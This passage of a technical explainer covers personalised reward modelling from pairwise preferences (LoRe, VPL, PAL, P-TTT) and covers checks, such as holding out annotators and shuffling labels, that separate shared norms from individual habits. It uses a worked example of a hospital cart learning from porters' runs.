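| Common components | wᵢ · φ(x) | The components φ | A weight on each component, wᵢ |
| Latent variable | r(x, z), with z drawn from q(z given i's comparisons) | The networks r and q | A distribution over z |
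| Mixture of types | rₖ(x) with probability πᵢₖ | A complete reward rₖ for each type | The probability of each type, πᵢₖ |

A learned vector works like the embeddings in GRID. It can change the reward in any way the network can represent, so a newcomer's vector is hard to fit from a few answers. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) limits these changes. It gives each person a separate adjustment to the reward model's parameters, but every adjustment has the form B × Wᵢ, where the matrix B is the same for everybody. People can therefore differ only in the few directions B allows.

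The second design uses the weighted sum of features from the corridor example, but a network learns the features. Barreto and colleagues, *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) and *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) proposed it at about the same time. Training fits the features and all the annotators' weights together, using the Bradley–Terry model. The features then stay fixed, so fitting a newcomer's weights is ordinary logistic regression. LoRe also requires each person's weights to be non-negative and add up to one. If some people like long replies and others dislike them, LoRe therefore needs one feature that rewards length and another that rewards brevity.

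Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, introduced the latent-variable design, known as VPL. A network called the encoder reads several comparisons from one person and returns a bell curve for z, a list of numbers that stands for whatever makes this person's preferences different. The reward network then scores replies using a draw from that curve. Training maximises

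average log-probability of the person's labels − β × KL(q, prior).

The prior is a standard bell curve, KL measures how far the encoder's curve is from it, and β sets the size of the penalty. When someone's comparisons give little information, the penalty keeps their curve close to the prior, much as shrinkage keeps an estimate close to the group average. The model needs no further training for a newcomer, because the encoder can produce their curve from their comparisons.

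In a mixture, the chance that person i prefers A to B is

Σₖ πᵢₖ × P(type k prefers A to B).

If πᵢₖ = 0.5 for two types, the person belongs to one or the other with equal probability. In LoRe, a weight of 0.5 on two components means that the person cares about both. *P-GenRM* (2026) uses types to help new users who have given little feedback. It clusters descriptions of existing users' preferences into prototypes and uses those as a starting point. PAL, one of the methods Bose and colleagues compare with LoRe, combines the two ideas by giving each person an ideal point that blends several prototype points. It scores replies by their distance from that ideal point.

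### Two components and five comparisons

Suppose a hospital has learned two common components, closeness to the left wall and speed, from its staff's comparisons of runs. Across the staff, the weight on closeness averages 0 and the weight on speed averages 1. Each weight has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated.

A new porter compares five pairs of runs. The runs in each pair are equally fast, but one scores two points higher on closeness, and the porter picks it in four of the five pairs. These answers alone suggest a weight of ln(4)/2 = 0.69, since a lead of 2 × 0.69 points gives an 80% chance of being picked. Combining them with the group's bell curve gives a most probable weight of 0.54. About four fifths of the information in this estimate comes from the porter and the rest from the group. The weight on speed comes entirely from the group, because the porter has never had to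 choose between a fast run and a slow one.

Now suppose the closer run was also two points slower in every pair, and the porter again picked it four times. The answers then depend only on the difference between the two weights. Approximate standard errors follow the ± signs.

| | Before any answers | Runs equally fast | Closer run always slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on closeness | 0 ± 1 | 0.54 ± 0.46 | 0.74 ± 0.75 |
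| Weight on speed | 1 ± 1 | 1 ± 1 | 0.26 ± 0.75 |
| Closeness minus speed | −1 ± 1.4 | −0.46 ± 1.1 | 0.49 ± 0.47 |

In the last column, the porter's answers determine the difference between the two weights fairly well, but their sum is still 1, the group's average. A porter with weights of 2.74 and 2.26 would give the same answers, no matter how many more pairs of this kind they saw.

The gap matters when the cart faces a different choice. After the five equally fast pairs, the model gives a 52% chance that the porter would accept a run that is two points closer but one point slower. The chance would be 75% if the porter's real weight on speed were 0, and 29% if it were 2.

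The porter's answers contain no information about speed, and methods differ in how they handle this. Logistic regression without a prior can't determine a weight for speed. LoRe requires the weights to add up to one, so with only two components, any estimate for closeness would also determine the estimate for speed. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) instead infers a distribution for each user and derives the weights from that.

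Choosing better questions helps more than any of these. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* chooses each new comparison based on how uncertain the model still is about the user's weights. For this porter, that would mean comparing two runs equally close to the wall, one fast and one slow. In simulated robot tasks, Poddar and colleagues needed half as many questions to reach the same performance when they chose questions expected to reveal the most about z.

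### Shared judgments of similarity, different ideals

A positive weight on closeness means that closer is always better. Many people have a favourite distance instead, and dislike being either nearer or further away. Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*, give each person an ideal point uᵢ, here the person's favourite run, and assume that people prefer whichever option is nearer to it. The squared distance from a run with features x is

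(x − uᵢ)ᵀ M (x − uᵢ),

where the matrix M sets how much a difference in each feature counts and how the features interact. Everybody shares M. The staff might all agree that an extra minute is a bigger difference than ten centimetres, yet have different favourite distances from the wall.

With d features, an ideal point consists of d numbers. M has D = d(d + 1)/2 distinct numbers, because the interaction between closeness and speed is the same as that between speed and closeness. One person alone must therefore supply at least d + D comparisons. When K people share M, they need D + Kd between them, which averages

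d + D/K

each. Every person still has to supply at least d comparisons, since nobody else's answers can locate that person's ideal point.

| Features | One person alone | Each of 5 people | Each of 50 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 65 | 21 | 11.1 |
| 100 | 5,150 | 1,110 | 201 |

These are minimums for an idealised case in which each answer shows exactly how much nearer one option is than the other. Ordinary choices are noisy and give less information, so more are needed, but Canal and colleagues prove that the number per person still grows roughly as d + d²/K. If M depends on only r combinations of the features, and enough people take part, this falls to roughly r per person. With ten features, the comparisons must also include at least 66 different runs.

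Canal and colleagues also used real data from 48 people who compared pairs drawn from 37 colours, each described by three features. With fewer than about 20 pairs per person, a shared M predicted people's choices slightly better than a separate M for each person. With more pairs, the separate Ms did better. If everyone had judged similarity in the same way, the separate Ms could at best have matched the shared one, so the shared M seems to have been a useful approximation rather than an exact description.

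Barreto and colleagues address a related question, which is how to divide a fixed number of labels among annotators. They bound the gap between a model's error on its training labels and its error on the whole population. For m raters with n comparisons each, the main term in the bound is proportional to

√[(W/n + B) / m],

where W is the average variance of the errors within one rater's comparisons and B is the variance between raters' average errors. More comparisons per rater reduce only the first part. With five raters, B/5 remains even if each of them answers a million questions.

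The bound is smallest when every label comes from a different person. Collecting labels this way suits representing a population, but it would be a poor way to learn personal weights, because one comparison can't separate a person's taste from noise. A practical design needs many people with at least a handful of comparisons each.

### How much a few comparisons help

Few-shot adaptation means adjusting a model to a new person from a few examples. Bose and colleagues trained LoRe on one set of users, then fitted only the weights for new users and tested it on their remaining choices. The table compares its accuracy with that of one pooled reward model.

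| Dataset | Comparisons per new user | Pooled | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very different users | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| PersonalLLM, similar users | 9 | 93.1% | 96.1% |
| Reddit summaries, 100 labels per training user | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| Reddit summaries, 150 labels per training user | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

The users in PersonalLLM are simulated as weighted averages of ten existing reward models, with weights that add up to one, which is exactly the form LoRe assumes. The Reddit annotators are real, but there were only 20 new ones. Using 50% more labels from each training user raised the pooled model's score by more than four points and LoRe's by half a point, so much of LoRe's advantage in the smaller dataset came from needing less data, not from capturing tastes that a pooled model never could.

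The ten-point gain on PRISM is large for four comparisons per person. LoRe's accuracy rose as new users supplied more comparisons, which suggests that the personal weights account for some of the gain. One could measure how much by giving each new user somebody else's weights and seeing how far the accuracy falls.

Barreto and colleagues tested their version on simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 features of a reply, such as its length or its number of adverbs. After ten comparisons from each of 500 new users, it predicted about 70% of their choices. Two language models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did no better than chance when given the same ten comparisons in their prompts. Fitting personal weights to the features of an ordinary pooled model didn't help either. A developer who trains without annotator IDs therefore can't count on adding personalisation later, because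 the pooled features may omit what people disagree about.

### A latent variable that carries no information

VPL's results vary far more between studies. Its main test used UltraFeedback-P, in which each simulated user judges replies by a single criterion, drawn from a set of two (helpfulness and honesty) or four. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) and *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the comparison with other language models.

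| Study | Two types: pooled | Two types: VPL | Four types: pooled | Four types: VPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poddar and colleagues, GPT-2 | 49.8% | 74.8% | 53.5% | 61.5% |
| Kim and Kim, Llama-3.2-3B | 62.3% | 62.4% | 57.1% | 57.0% |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B | 49.9% | 50.2% | 58.5% | 58.6% |

The set-ups can't have been identical, since even the pooled scores differ. Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which all their users agreed, so with two types of user a pooled model could do no better than chance. Their users also answered questions from a small fixed set. Both choices are reasonable for showing that the method can work, but they make the 25-point gain a best case.

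Kim and Kim traced the missing gains to posterior collapse. If the reward network can fit the labels about as well without z, the encoder can minimize the training loss by returning the prior for everyone, which makes the KL penalty zero and turns VPL into a pooled model. With four types, no part of z varied between users at any penalty Kim and Kim tried. With two types and a medium penalty, 88% of the numbers in z varied, but accuracy was no better than the pooled model's, so a latent variable can differ between people without helping to predict what they want.

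Kim and Kim's diagnostic swaps the chosen and rejected replies in one person's comparisons and gives the result to the encoder. The swapped data describe someone with exactly opposite tastes, so the average of z should change. It changed sign in a working model but didn't change in the collapsed ones. Kim and Kim added a training penalty that encourages this reversal and made two changes to the networks. With the 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose to 61.6% for four types but only to 63.3% for two.

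### Personal vectors that memorise

A person's weights can also fit the training labels too well. If a person has four comparisons and at least four weights, some set of weights can usually reproduce all four answers, even if the person answered at random. Barreto and colleagues warn that with too many features, their model in effect becomes a separate reward model for each rater. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* suggests choosing the number of components beyond which adding more explains little extra variation.

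A reward model that memorises its training users predicts their choices better than those of new users. In the PRISM test, PAL predicted 70.8% of new choices by the people it had trained on, nearly the same as LoRe, but only 59.0% of choices by new people. VPL scored 64.6% and 58.2%. For new people, both were less accurate than the pooled model, which does not personalise and scored two points higher than PAL.

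Wang and colleagues found a more extreme case when they put each user's past comparisons in the reward model's prompt. On the two-type data, this raised one model's accuracy on its training examples from 48% to 97%, but its accuracy on new examples was only 53%. When they reversed the labels on the past comparisons, an average of 86% of the previously correct predictions stayed the same across their tests.

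Some predictions should stay the same after such a reversal, since a few odd answers needn't outweigh what everyone else prefers. But the result and the gap between 97% and 53% together suggest that the models had learned to recognise a user's history without learning which replies the user liked. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on cues such as the user's earlier questions.

Their own method, P-TTT, writes the direction of each preference into the model. For every past comparison, it changes a small set of the model's parameters, W, by

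η × v × (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ,

where k⁺ and k⁻ are the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected replies, v is a direction linked to high reward, and η sets the size of the step. Reversing the labels swaps k⁺ with k⁻ and so reverses the whole change. In tests, it altered 78% of the predictions. With Llama-3.2-1B, P-TTT reached 74.5% on two types and 64.6% on four. The closest competitor, the method from *One Adapts to Any* (2026), scored 70.7% and 62.3%. It learns starting weights from which a few comparisons are enough to adapt to a new person. All these users were simulated, so the scores show that the methods can recover preferences of a known form, not how stable or varied real tastes are.

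### When the person stands in for the topic

People who write their own prompts choose what they will be judging. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of medical experts, who ask about specialised subjects and also prefer detailed, technical replies. Suppose experts ask only about medicine and choose the detailed reply, while everyone else asks only about cooking and chooses the short one. Experts may like detail on every subject, or everyone may like detail on medical questions. Both explanations fit every label, but they predict different choices when a medical expert asks about cooking.

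In causal terms, the person is a confounder, because who they are affects both the prompt and the choice. More labels of the same kind can't fix this. The training data needs overlap, meaning that each kind of person has some chance of judging each kind of prompt.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this on HH-RLHF, which contains both requests for help and attempts to provoke harmful replies. They used a version with simulated labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness on every pair of replies, and varied how often the annotator's aim matched the type of prompt. They trained three reward models and gave each the annotator's aim. When aim and prompt always matched in training, all three models predicted well on new matching examples but got less than 55% of mismatched ones right. Accuracy on mismatched examples improved as the training data included more of them.

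A shared representation of the text with a separate output for each aim also did better than a single network that took the aim as an extra input. Training the shared representation to contain no information about the annotator's aim helped further, especially when mismatched examples were scarce. Neither change was enough to make a model work if it had seen no mismatched examples. The experiment was also easier than real life, where annotators' aims aren't labeled.

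Features of the replies can be confounded in the same way, as when the run closer to the wall was always the slower one. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated people who cared about truthfulness, but three times as much about following instructions. As the correlation between the two in the training data rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6% on similar data, but from 64.5% to 57.8% on data where the correlation was negative. A developer who tested only on similar data would have missed most of this loss in accuracy. The correlation between truthfulness and following instructions is 0.63 across UltraFeedback.

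This casts some doubt on the PRISM result for LoRe. Bose and colleagues fitted each new person's weights to half of that person's conversations and tested them on the other half, so the same person chose the subjects of both. Weights that partly encode the fact that someone asks about politics would improve predictions in that test and worsen them elsewhere. The Reddit annotators judged summaries of other people's posts, and LoRe's gains on that data were smaller, though the datasets differ in many other ways.

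The remedy is to have people judge replies to some prompts they didn't write. Community Alignment already includes some prompts for which many people judged the same replies. A hospital can do this by showing every driver the same films, including some from wards where they never work.

### Newcomers and demographic labels

None of these designs can personalise rewards for someone without data about them. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) notes that standard personalised reward models generally need a persistent user ID or a history of interactions. For a model with common components, the natural fallback is to use the average weights, which give the average of everybody's rewards. In a latent-variable model, if half the staff are near z = −1 and half near z = +1, the average is z = 0, and the reward there may suit nobody. Averaging the predictions over many draws of z is safer than using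 the average z.

Age, gender or nationality may do little to fill the gap. Bose and colleagues object that such categories can overlook differences within each group, and Raj's finding that demographics explained very little supports them. If gender explained 2% of the variation in porters' weight on closeness, knowing the new porter's gender would cut the standard error from 1 to 0.99, whereas five comparisons cut it to 0.46.

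Some labels are much more informative than that. If nearly all night porters keep left, knowing that the newcomer works nights could be more useful than five comparisons. The hospital can check how informative a label is by measuring how much of the variation in its existing drivers' weights the label explains. Either way, it should let the newcomer's own answers override the label.

### Common components are not norms

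A model that predicts each person well needs components that describe how people differ, and these needn't be things that people value in common. For example, if half the staff have a weight of +1 on closeness to the wall and the other half have a weight of −1, closeness is a common component of the model even though the staff's average weight on it is zero.

Barreto and colleagues' simulations include this kind of population. In one setting, every user was equally likely to like or dislike each of the 13 features, independently of the others, so the population as a whole had no preference about any of them. With at least 32 learned components, their model predicted new users' choices almost as well as it did in populations that mostly agreed. It succeeded because it used the same set of components to describe every user's tastes.

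The components themselves aren't unique either. Take a porter with a weight of 0.5 on closeness and 1 on speed. Replace the two components with their sum and their difference (closeness minus speed), and weights of 0.75 and −0.25 give every run the same score as before:

0.75 × (closeness + speed) − 0.25 × (closeness − speed) = 0.5 × closeness + 1 × speed.

The same change works for every other porter, so no amount of data on their choices could show whether the hospital's staff think in terms of closeness and speed or of the two combinations. LoRe's restrictions on the weights rule out some of these alternatives, but only by assumption.

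Even if everybody has a large positive weight on a component, that shows only that they share a preference, not that they expect it of one another. A norm that everyone obeys may not appear in the model at all. If every filmed run includes a stop at the crossing, no comparison involves a run without one, and the model can predict all five drivers perfectly without a component for stopping.

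## Testing whether the shared part is really shared

A model can predict all five drivers well and still be wrong about what they share, so the hospital needs checks that could expose the mistake. Some reuse the recordings it already has, while others require new drivers or asking the staff a few questions.

### Hold out whole people

The usual way to test a model is to set aside some runs, fit the model to the rest and check how well it predicts the ones set aside. Suppose four drivers keep about 1 metre from the left wall, the fifth keeps about 0.2 metres, and each varies by about 0.1 metres from run to run. If the hospital sets aside a few runs from every driver, a model with a personal part for each driver predicts them to within about 0.1 metres. The model was fitted to the fifth driver's other runs, so the test can't reveal that keeping close to the wall is a personal habit.

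The next test leaves out one driver entirely, fits the model to the other four, and uses their average to predict the missing driver. The prediction is off by 0.8 metres for the wall-hugger. It is off by 0.2 metres for each of the others, because the average used to predict them includes the wall-hugger. Across all five, the typical error rises from 0.1 to 0.41 metres. Stops at the crossing are just as easy to predict as before.

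*Beyond Demographics* (2025) calls these two tests the instance split and the annotator split. The choice of test can change which model scores higher. In *You Are What You Annotate* (2023), adding a learned vector for each annotator lowered a text model's accuracy on seven of eight datasets, by 0.5 to 6.7 points, when the model was tested on annotators absent from training.

Results for a single held-out person are hard to interpret. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) studied datasets of questions written by paid workers. On one of them, OpenBookQA, holding out small sets of workers lowered a model's performance by 12 to 23 points compared with random test sets of the same size. Holding out one worker at a time lowered performance in only about half the cases, partly because some workers write easier questions than others. Similarly, a driver who works only in straight corridors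 would be easy to predict, so all the drivers should cover the same routes. Five drivers also give only five results, however many runs each makes.

### Refit without each person in turn

The same five fits show which conclusions depend on one driver. Leaving out driver i moves the group average by

(average of the others − driver i's value) / n.

Removing the wall-hugger raises the average distance from 0.84 to 1.0 metres, while removing any one of the others lowers it to 0.80. The median stays at 1.0 no matter who is removed, so it is a safer summary here.

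The analyst has to make every choice again for each refit, including the number of types and the size of any penalty. If someone added "distance from the left wall" to the list of features after watching the wall-hugger, that choice depended on the wall-hugger too.

Leaving out one person at a time can miss a habit that two people share. If two of the five drivers kept 0.2 metres from the wall, the average would be 0.68 metres. Leaving out one of them would raise it only to 0.8, while leaving out both would raise it to 1.0. Five drivers make only ten pairs, so the hospital can try leaving out each pair.

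Unanimous behaviour always passes this test. If all five drivers stop, any four of them also stop, so refitting with one driver left out adds no evidence for stopping.

### Shuffle the names

Separate estimates for different people nearly always differ a little, even when the people have identical values. To measure how much variation to expect from chance alone, the hospital can shuffle the drivers' names across the runs, refit the model, record how much the personal parts vary, and repeat this a thousand times. If the personal parts vary no more with the real names than they typically do with shuffled names, the data give no good evidence of personal differences.

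This test needs several runs per driver, because with one run each, shuffling only relabels the drivers. Suppose each driver has two runs, and exactly two of the ten runs hug the wall. Shuffling the names would give both to the same driver one time in nine, so finding that they belong to one driver is weak evidence of a habit. With three runs each and three that hug the wall, all three would fall to one driver one time in 91. With four runs each and four that hug the wall, all four would do so one time in 969.

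The shuffle should also swap drivers' names only between runs from the same shift. If the driver who hugs the wall works nights, swapping names between day and night runs tests for differences between the shifts as well as between the drivers. If the night shift has only one driver, the hospital would have to film a second one before names could be swapped within that shift.

Competence scores in cultural consensus analysis have the same problem. *Competence, Agreement, and Luck* (2013) starts from Weller's finding that the model produces different scores, sometimes substantially different, even for equally competent informants. For example, if five informants all have a competence of 0.7 and answer 40 true-or-false questions, luck alone would typically put the highest score about 0.26 above the lowest, even if we knew the right answers. The paper provides a test of whether the differences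 are larger than luck would produce, with tables of cutoffs for different kinds of dataset. A researcher should run this test before deciding that a low scorer is poorly informed.

*Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)* (2016) measures how much better the inferred answers and competence scores predict people's responses than guessing does. This comes closer to testing the shared part than shuffling names does, because shuffling tests only the personal parts.

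### Check that people could have acted otherwise

Suppose the drivers stop on all 100 of their runs, but on 60 of them they had to, because the automatic door was still opening. Only the other 40 runs show a driver choosing to stop. If one driver made 36 of those 40 runs, the hospital has learned mostly about that driver. It should therefore count, for each driver, the runs on which driving on was both possible and tempting.

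An algorithm has to assume something about choices that nobody faced, and algorithms differ in what they assume. The method of Shah and colleagues can forbid a place just because nobody went there. *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) instead treats every action as permitted in situations that the demonstrator never reached. Neither assumption is evidence about the staff, but the hospital can get evidence by propping the door open and giving the drivers an urgent delivery.

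### Drivers who learned from the same person

All these checks compare the drivers with one another, so they can't detect a habit that all the drivers share but the rest of the hospital doesn't. Suppose one trainer taught all five. Each driver's departure from the hospital's values is then

δᵢ = t + eᵢ,

where t is the trainer's influence, the same for everybody, and eᵢ is the driver's own. Like the constant c that could move freely between the shared and personal parts, t cancels when we compare drivers, so removing a driver or shuffling the names doesn't reveal it.

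The loss of information can be large. If the departures have variance B and any two of them have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

(B / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If the drivers were independent, the variance of their average would be B/n. When the correlation between drivers is ρ, n drivers are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ten drivers with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent drivers.

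| Correlation between departures | 5 drivers | 10 drivers | 100 drivers | Unlimited drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.6 | 8.5 | 34 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The last column is 1/ρ, so if the correlation is 0.5, filming everyone the trainer ever taught is worth no more than filming two independent drivers. Recruiting drivers from several trainers helps much more. Ten drivers, two from each of five trainers, are worth 6.7 independent drivers if the correlation exists only between people with the same trainer.

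Consensus analysis can go wrong in the same way. Three unanimous informants with a competence of 0.7 give odds of 182 to 1 that their answer is correct, but only if they answer independently. If two of them repeat what the third told them, the odds are 5.7 to 1.

Annotation firms can create this problem by hiring and training people the same way, or by paying them all to work fast. *Cascading Biases* (2022) trained models on data from annotators who took shortcuts and tested them on everyone else's. A model trained on data from the fastest third of annotators reached 84.3% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for a model trained on the same amount of data from a random set of annotators. Most of the other shortcuts also lowered accuracy. Part of the drop comes from poorer work, since the shortcut-takers produced fewer valid examples. But a developer whose annotators all took the same shortcut would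 have no other annotators' data to test on.

Nobody can estimate ρ from a single office. A developer needs labels from at least two firms, and a hospital needs drivers from at least two trainers, preferably more.

### When a group's custom passes for a general value

Learning from one cultural group carries the same risk on a larger scale. For *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino. Participants played a cooking game in which each player makes onion soup in one half of a kitchen. In the first 60-second round, the participant had onions close to the stove, while the other player, secretly a computer program, had to walk further. The participant could put an onion on a bridge between the two halves, which helped the other player but took up the participant's own time.

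On average, Latino participants shared 0.24 onions per soup and White participants shared 0.14. Oliveira and colleagues cut the recordings into 2,958 short sequences, each from picking up an onion to putting it down. They pooled the sequences by group and ran maximum-entropy IRL on each pool. Relative to a value of 1 for having onions in one's own pot, the learned value of the other player having an onion was 0.27 for the Latino group and 0.08 for the White group.

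These values then guided agents in a new task, where each could keep its money or give some to a poorer agent. The agent with the values from the Latino group gave more often. The researchers decided by hand that "the other player has an onion" corresponds to "the other agent has money". They haven't tested whether people from the two groups would differ in the same way. They cite a study of Maasai men who played a trust game differently when it was presented as a local gift-giving tradition.

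If the study had recruited only the White participants, IRL would have returned 0.08, and an agent would have applied it to everyone it met. Holding out participants or shuffling their names could not have shown that another group in the same country behaves differently, because that requires data from the other group.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and attribute some other difference to culture. Men shared more than women, and gender had twice the effect of cultural group. Women made up 78% of the White group but only 52% of the Latino group. If men shared 0.2 more onions per soup, this imbalance alone would create a gap of about 0.05 between the groups, half of what the study found. Oliveira and colleagues report that the Latino group was still significantly more generous after they controlled for gender, age and politics. But the IRL step pooled each group's sequences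 without these adjustments, so the gap between 0.08 and 0.27 may partly reflect gender.

Individuals also vary a great deal within each group. The standard deviations, 0.28 and 0.21 onions per soup, are at least twice the gap between the averages. A useful test would be to fit the rewards with some participants held out, then check whether each held-out participant fits their own group's reward better than the other group's.

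Sharing also depended on whether participants had just received help. In the second round, participants took the harder side, and half of them played with a program that passed them onions. Those participants shared about twice as much in the third round as in the first, while the rest hardly changed. A single fixed weight on sharing can't represent this change. The change fits Bicchieri's idea of a preference that depends on what others do, although it could equally be gratitude.

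### A norm, a habit or a constraint

A pattern that appears in every group may still not be a norm. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) calls a behaviour normative when a conventional pattern of approval or disapproval supports it, so a convention without that support isn't a norm. A later version, *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), adds that these reactions show bystanders what is acceptable. Bicchieri instead defines norms by people's expectations. The hospital can collect evidence of both reactions and expectations.

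| What to look for | Constraint | Common habit | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone does otherwise | Impossible until the situation changes | Nobody minds | Others object |
| Doing otherwise becomes more tempting | No change | People soon drop it | Many people keep to it |
| Staff say what colleagues expect | "There's no other way" | "Nothing in particular" | "You have to stop" |

An unpunished exception is especially informative. If four drivers keep a metre from the wall in front of colleagues and nobody objects, the hospital has no general rule about driving close to it. Language models often miss this kind of evidence. In one of the tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly concluded that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw other agents break this supposed rule 173 times without a penalty, but dropped this conclusion only after being penalised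 itself. The model completed its task without a violation in 44% of cases when it had to infer the norm and 91% when it was told the norm, so most of the difficulty was in inferring the norm.

Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, directly tested whether language models can tell an individual's quirk from a group's norm. A newcomer joined a group of models that discussed exam questions. If its message broke a hidden norm, such as a requirement to include a lightning-bolt symbol, the others answered only "No response." Individual members also had quirks that nobody enforced, but the newcomers copied those too, and the systems that followed the norm best also copied the most quirks. In one case, the system's written description of the norm required the lightning bolt and all three of the members' quirks, which were a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish".

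Giving the quirks a drawback didn't help. Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and gave group members quirks that used up many of those words, such as opening with a sonnet. With the strongest model, accuracy and norm-following both fell by more than half. Preschool children, by contrast, copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a drawback.

Li and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they gave every other agent in the community a habit that nobody enforced. GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook the habit for the norm, and its score stayed perfect on six of eight norms. But it had already mastered these norms, and a red cross marked every violation, which is a much clearer signal than silence.

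Wynn and colleagues suggest asking whether the group would have punished a message without a particular feature. In their setting, a newcomer could find out by omitting one feature at a time. The hospital can show staff a film of a cart rolling slowly through the crossing and ask whether they would say anything to the driver, but it shouldn't send real carts through to see how staff react.

#### What people give up to comply

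Kasenberg and Scheutz measure how much a rule matters by observing what happens when it conflicts with another. The analyst writes the candidate rules in a formal logic. The size of a violation is the number of time steps one would have to delete from the run for the rule to hold, with later steps counting less. The algorithm then searches for the rule weights that best explain the demonstrator's choices.

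In their test, an agent on a 3-by-3 grid wanted to reach a good square, and a bad square lay directly in the way. The route depended on how much the bad square mattered compared with the good one:

| Relative weight on avoiding the bad square | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Below 1.82 | Went straight through it |
| 1.82 to 9.5 | Went round through the centre |
| 9.5 to 14 | Took the long way round |
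| Above 14 | Gave up on the good square |

Each route therefore narrows the ratio only to a range. When the true ratio was 3, the algorithm estimated 2.1, which is in the right range and produces the same behaviour. More varied conflicts would narrow the range further. For the crossing, that means watching whether drivers still stop when they are late, or when they carry blood for an operation.

A long detour around the bad square shows that a driver cares about avoiding it, but not whether the reason is a norm or a strong personal dislike. The analyst applies the method to one demonstrator at a time and supplies the list of possible norms, so other evidence is needed to show that a norm exists.

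Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, show how easily an algorithm can find norms that aren't there. They gave simulated agents random rewards for the squares of a grid and no norms, but an algorithm that searches for rules the agents seem to follow still found some. In many of the 50 trials, obeying the inferred rules earned nearly as much reward as the agent's own policy.

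They present this as a strength, since the rules describe the behaviour well. But it is a warning for anyone trying to detect norms, because the algorithm scores a rule by how much better the agent obeys it than random movement would, and almost any purposeful behaviour beats random movement. A stricter comparison would use drivers who have the same goals but no reason to think anyone cares how they drive.

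#### What people say they expect

The hospital can also ask its staff three questions about the crossing. How many of your colleagues stop there? How many of them think you should? Would you still stop if nobody else did and nobody minded? The first two cover Bicchieri's empirical and normative expectations, and the third asks whether the preference depends on them. The hospital can compare staff's guesses about their colleagues with what those colleagues say about themselves. People may give the answer that sounds responsible, so these questions work best alongside evidence of how staff react when someone doesn't stop.

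### An audit of the corridor

Suppose the same trainer taught all five drivers, and each driver has made 20 runs. They stopped at the crossing on every run. The door was already open on 40 of the 100 runs, eight for each driver. There were no beds in the corridor, so the drivers could choose any distance from the wall.

| Check | Stopping at the crossing | Hugging the left wall |
|---|---|---|
| Hold out each driver | The other four predict every stop | Typical error rises from 0.1 to 0.41 metres |
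| Refit without each driver | No change, as with any unanimous behaviour | Average distance depends on one driver, the median doesn't |
| Shuffle the names | No differences to test | The habit clearly belongs to one driver |
| Chance to act otherwise | On 40 runs, spread over all five drivers | On every run |
| Independence | One trainer, so perhaps fewer than two drivers' worth of evidence | The same |
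| Evidence of a norm | None yet | Four drivers keep away from the wall and nobody objects |

The hospital can say that these five drivers stop at the crossing even when they could go straight through, but not that nearly all the staff do. Even if the five were independent and chosen at random, up to 45% of staff might not stop, and that limit doesn't hold here because the five shared a trainer. The hospital also can't call stopping a norm until it has seen how people react to a cart that doesn't stop, or asked them what they expect. The cart should stop anyway, because an unnecessary stop takes a few seconds and a missed one could injure somebody. The most useful additional data would come from drivers taught by a second trainer.

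The recordings show that one driver has a lasting habit of driving close to the wall and that the other four don't share it. They also suggest that the hospital doesn't require it of everyone, but they don't show whether the habit is rare. The cart's default should be the median distance of 1 metre, since none of the five normally drives at the average of 0.84. The hospital should keep the fifth driver's runs under that driver's ID and ask why the driver stays close to the wall. If the reason is that cleaning machines need the rest of the corridor at night, the hospital should film a second night porter before changing the night carts.
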